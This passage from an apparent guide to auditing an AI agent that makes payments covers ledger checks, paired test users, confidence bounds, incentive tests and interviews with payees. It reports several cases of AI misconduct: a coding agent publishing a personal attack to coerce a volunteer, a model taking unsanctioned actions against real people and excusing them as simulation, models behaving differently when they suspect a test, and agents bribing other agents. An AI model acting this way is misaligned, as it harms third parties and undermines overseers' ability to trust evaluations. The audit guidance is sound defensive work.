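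Some tasks triggered several rules, so the rows add up to more than 52. The result looks excellent because the rules caught all 51 tasks the researchers had labelled abusive, with one false alarm.

Rules like these will probably do worse on new tasks. The researchers wrote them after reading and labelling all 303 tasks, so they already knew which words the abusive ones used, and then tested the rules on the same 303. The rules will miss new abusive tasks that use other words and flag some harmless tasks that happen to use the same ones.

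Mehta and Deshkumar argue that finishing the labels first prevented circularity. This kept the rules from influencing most of the labels, but the pair could still draw on the labels when writing the rules. The rules also flagged two tasks that one researcher had considered borderline, and after another discussion the pair counted both as abusive. Without that discussion, there might have been three false alarms. They also excluded obvious test posts and spam from the false-alarm count.

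People can also evade the rules once they know them, as the researchers acknowledge. A poster can reword a request, keep the conversation on the site, or split a task for 500 workers into ten tasks for 50 each.

The rule that produced most of the flags, many workers at a low price, also matches an honest survey that pays 1,000 people $5 each. Operators can use these rules to decide, with little effort, which offers a person reads first. To measure how well the rules work, the auditor should leave them unchanged, collect a month of new offers, and have people who don't know the rules label those offers.

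### Test users who differ only in opinion

The ledger shows whom the agent paid, but real customers differ in many ways. If happy customers get more credits, it may be because they order more and so have more late parcels. The auditor can remove these differences by creating test users who are identical except for an opinion.

Suppose an auditor sends the agent messages from 2,000 test users in random order, all reporting the same late parcel in the same polite words. Half add "I think your new kettle is great", and half add "I think your new kettle is poor". The agent can give each user at most one credit. It gives credits to 120 of the 1,000 users who praise Northway's kettle and 80 of the 1,000 who criticize it.

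The rates are 12% and 8%, a gap of four percentage points. To judge whether this is chance, the auditor works out the standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary if the test were repeated:

√(0.12 × 0.88 / 1,000 + 0.08 × 0.92 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0134

The standard error is 1.34 percentage points, so the gap is about three standard errors. If the agent treated both groups alike, a gap at least this large in either direction would turn up in about three tests in 1,000. The 95% confidence interval for the true gap runs from about 1.4 to 6.6 points. With 100 users in each group and the same percentages, the gap would be less than one standard error, and the auditor couldn't tell whether the agent treated the groups differently.

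Each user can receive at most one credit because the formula treats every user as a separate yes or no. If the agent could give a user more than one credit, all 40 extra credits might have gone to one person. The users also have to be independent, so the agent shouldn't remember one test conversation during the next.

An auditor who compares 20 opinions should expect about one gap of at least two standard errors by chance. The auditor can reduce the risk of a false alarm by deciding in advance which comparisons count and repeating any surprising result with new users.

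The auditor has to read the agent's messages as well as count the credits, because an agent can pay critics and fans equal totals and still use the payments to influence ratings. For example, it might give each group 100 credits but tell only the critics that theirs will arrive once they have changed their rating. An agent that has learned to target unhappy users might even pay critics more often than fans.

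### Giving the agent a reason to pay

An agent that behaves well while answering questions about parcels may behave differently when a payment would help it succeed. Anthropic (2026) cites a coding agent that published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code, to coerce the volunteer into reversing the decision. The next part of the audit therefore gives the agent a goal that a forbidden payment would help it reach, without mentioning payment.

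Northway's auditor could give a copy of the agent $500 in fake money and a group of simulated customers. In half the runs, the agent would have to raise the kettle's average rating from 3.9 to 4.3 by Friday. In the other half, it would only have to answer questions. One customer would hint that they might change their two-star rating in return for a payment. The auditor would then compare how often the agent made a forbidden offer in each half. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) similarly tests whether one AI agent can win another's approval by comparing runs in which the first agent is instructed to persuade, deceive or coerce with runs in which it has no such instructions.

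The auditor should run the test without the payment software's limits to see what the model tries to do, and again with the limits to see which payments get through.

An agent in such a test should not be able to reach a real person or a real wallet. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

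Suppose Northway's agent makes no forbidden offers in 300 runs. This is good news, but the true rate could still be above zero. If the agent breaks the rule with probability p in each run, the chance of seeing no violations in 300 independent runs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

If an auditor finds no forbidden offers in 300 test runs, they can rule out only rates above about 1%, at 95% confidence. At a 1% rate, an agent that handled 50,000 similar cases a year would make 500 forbidden offers. Ruling out rates above 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs with no forbidden offers. The runs also have to cover different situations, because the auditor would learn little more from 300 copies of one conversation with the names changed than from a few runs.

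### Tests of bribery in 2026

Two studies from 2026 put AI agents in situations where improper payments could help them, though the agents dealt with each other, not with people. Baltaji and Varshney (2026), in *When Transparency Backfires*, ran 4,320 five-player games. In every round, each player received ten points and could put some into a shared pool, which returned points to everybody. One player, the leader, could fine the others. In some versions, players could also offer the leader points, with a note attached.

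All the players had instructions to maximise their own earnings, and nobody told them to bribe. In groups that ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, some paid the leader anyway. Among players who put nothing into the pool, those who offered the leader a payment received an average fine of 1.8 points, compared with 7.7 for those who didn't. When the leader had instructions to put the group's earnings first, the averages fell to 0.7 and 2.3. Players in groups that ran on Claude Haiku 5.5 rarely offered the leader anything.

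An operator therefore can't assume that a result for one model applies to another, and should repeat the audit after switching models. The study also gives a reason not to rely on publishing the ledger, since showing every player the past offers and fines had mixed effects. When one player was programmed to contribute nothing and offer the leader a point each round, disclosure reduced the group's earnings. People who see payments go unpunished may learn that paying works.

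In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, Vedanta and Kumaraguru (2026) gave models government roles, such as running a treasury, under three ways of dividing authority. Another model then judged the transcripts for abuses of power, including improper exchanges of value. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share of runs with these abuses ranged from 0% to 60%, depending on who could check whom. Light safeguards helped in some settings but did not reliably prevent severe failures.

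The result supports placing limits outside the model, but the numbers are imprecise and the models are now old. The percentages seem to come from only about ten runs in each of those settings. By the formula above, zero violations in ten runs is compatible with a true violation rate as high as about 26%.

### When the agent suspects a test

A test is most useful when the agent behaves as it would with real customers, but a capable model may notice that the test is artificial. This can distort the result in either direction. The agent may buy ratings because it thinks the customers are simulated and nobody will be misled, or it may refuse a payment it would normally make because it suspects its honesty is being tested.

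AISI met both problems when it investigated the July incident. During the exercise, Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real person's software project and described that person as part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, placed this and other models in simulated versions of the task. Newer models from Anthropic attacked less often but were much more likely to suspect that they were being tested for alignment, meaning whether they act as their developers intend, so the researchers couldn't tell how much of the improvement was real. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the explanation.

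Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model thinks it is in a simulation. That seems right, since Mythos 5 had used the excuse of being in a simulation while targeting a real person. If an agent buys a five-star rating in a test and its reasoning includes "these customers are probably fake", the auditor should still count this as a violation.

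Most of the models also often went ahead with the attack in situations where they said, when asked directly, that it would harm real people. An auditor who only asks the agent "Would you pay for a good review?" will therefore learn little about what it does. Mythos 5 gave poor reasons for believing what suited its task, and the researchers warn that such reasoning can mislead software that monitors a model's thoughts. An agent could give similarly poor reasons in the "purpose" field of a payment. The investigation covered hacking, so it doesn't establish that agents do this with money, but it is a good reason to compare the stated purpose with the offer itself.

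More realistic tests should help. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes scenarios that none of the tested models could reliably tell from real use. An operator has an advantage in building such tests because it can replay its own past conversations with a fake wallet.

The ledger provides another check. Suppose the agent made no forbidden offers in 300 tests, but nine of 300 randomly sampled real payments were forbidden. Either the agent behaves differently in the tests or the tests are too easy, and in both cases the operator should rely on the ledger over the test results.

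### Asking the payees

Neither the ledger nor a simulated customer can show what real people thought they were agreeing to. A customer might have read "good or bad" in the offer and still assumed that they wouldn't get another offer if they left a bad review.

The auditor should interview people chosen at random from three groups: those the agent paid, those who declined, and those who did the task and received nothing. Interviewing only the people who were paid would make the payments look better than they were. The last group won't appear in a list of payments, so the auditor has to find them through the offers.

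The interviewer can start by asking reviewers "What did you think you had to do to get the money?" before showing them the offer. The next questions can be who they thought was paying, what would have happened if they had given the opposite opinion, and whether they felt able to refuse. If 12 of 40 reviewers say they expected to be paid only for praise, the offer's wording has failed, whatever Northway meant by it.

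Interviewees deserve a fee for their time, and the fee has to be the same whatever they say. The agent under audit shouldn't arrange the interviews or pay for them.

### What the report should include

"We found no significant problems" is nearly useless without the numbers behind it. The auditor should report how many offers, payments and tests they examined, how many broke the rule, and the highest violation rate consistent with the evidence. They should also report harmless payments that the agent refused.

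The audit report should also state the model version, its instructions and the payment limits, since changing any of them can change the result. It should list the comparisons the auditor planned in advance and any records the operator withheld. If the agent failed a test and the operator fixed the problem, the report should give the results from before and after the fix, and the second test should use new cases.

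Northway should correct the effects of a violation as well as report it. If the agent paid for 30 five-star ratings, it should remove them from the average or ask the review site to do so. Northway should also tell the customers involved, who may have posted something misleading without knowing it.

### Who should audit?

The person who runs the sales campaign shouldn't audit it. A small charity might ask its treasurer and one outside volunteer to do the audit. A company that pays thousands of people, or whose agent gives advice, should hire an auditor who doesn't depend on the agent's success. The company should also agree beforehand that it can't veto the auditor's findings.

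Preparing for an outside review can itself be useful. While assembling material to share with METR, an independent evaluation organisation, Anthropic found the transcripts that its first search had missed.

The auditor needs the ledger, the full text of the offers and replies, the stored limits with a history of who changed them, and the agent's instructions. They also need a working copy of the agent, with its memory and tools, to run the tests. A public chat window is not enough, because the agent's choice of whom to invite may never appear there. If the operator uses another company's model, the auditor may not have access to the model's training or full reasoning, and should state this in the report.

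This access puts payees' privacy at risk. A dishonest campaign would want a file that links names, opinions and payments, and a list of people who criticised a government could put them in danger. But the auditor can't check whether payments depended on opinions without linking the two.

One answer is to give different people different levels of access. In the AISI investigation, a few researchers at AISI and Anthropic had access to the full transcripts, while a larger group saw versions with sensitive information removed. Northway could replace each name with a number before the audit and have someone outside the audit team keep the list matching numbers to names. That person would contact the people chosen for interviews. The auditor would combine ratings and payments on one secure computer, keep the totals, and delete the combined file once the period for challenging the findings ended.

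Publishing the data needs similar care. Mehta and Deshkumar planned to release totals openly, but to give the raw data only to people who state their institution and purpose. They also removed passwords, contact details and wallet addresses from their examples. An operator should avoid publishing results for very small groups, since a statement like "one of the two reviewers in this village was critical" may identify somebody.

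Crypto payments need an extra precaution because anyone can read a public blockchain, usually for as long as it exists. If an agent pays people $20 for an interview about depression, the transfer should carry only a reference number, and the operator should keep the reason for the payment in its private records.
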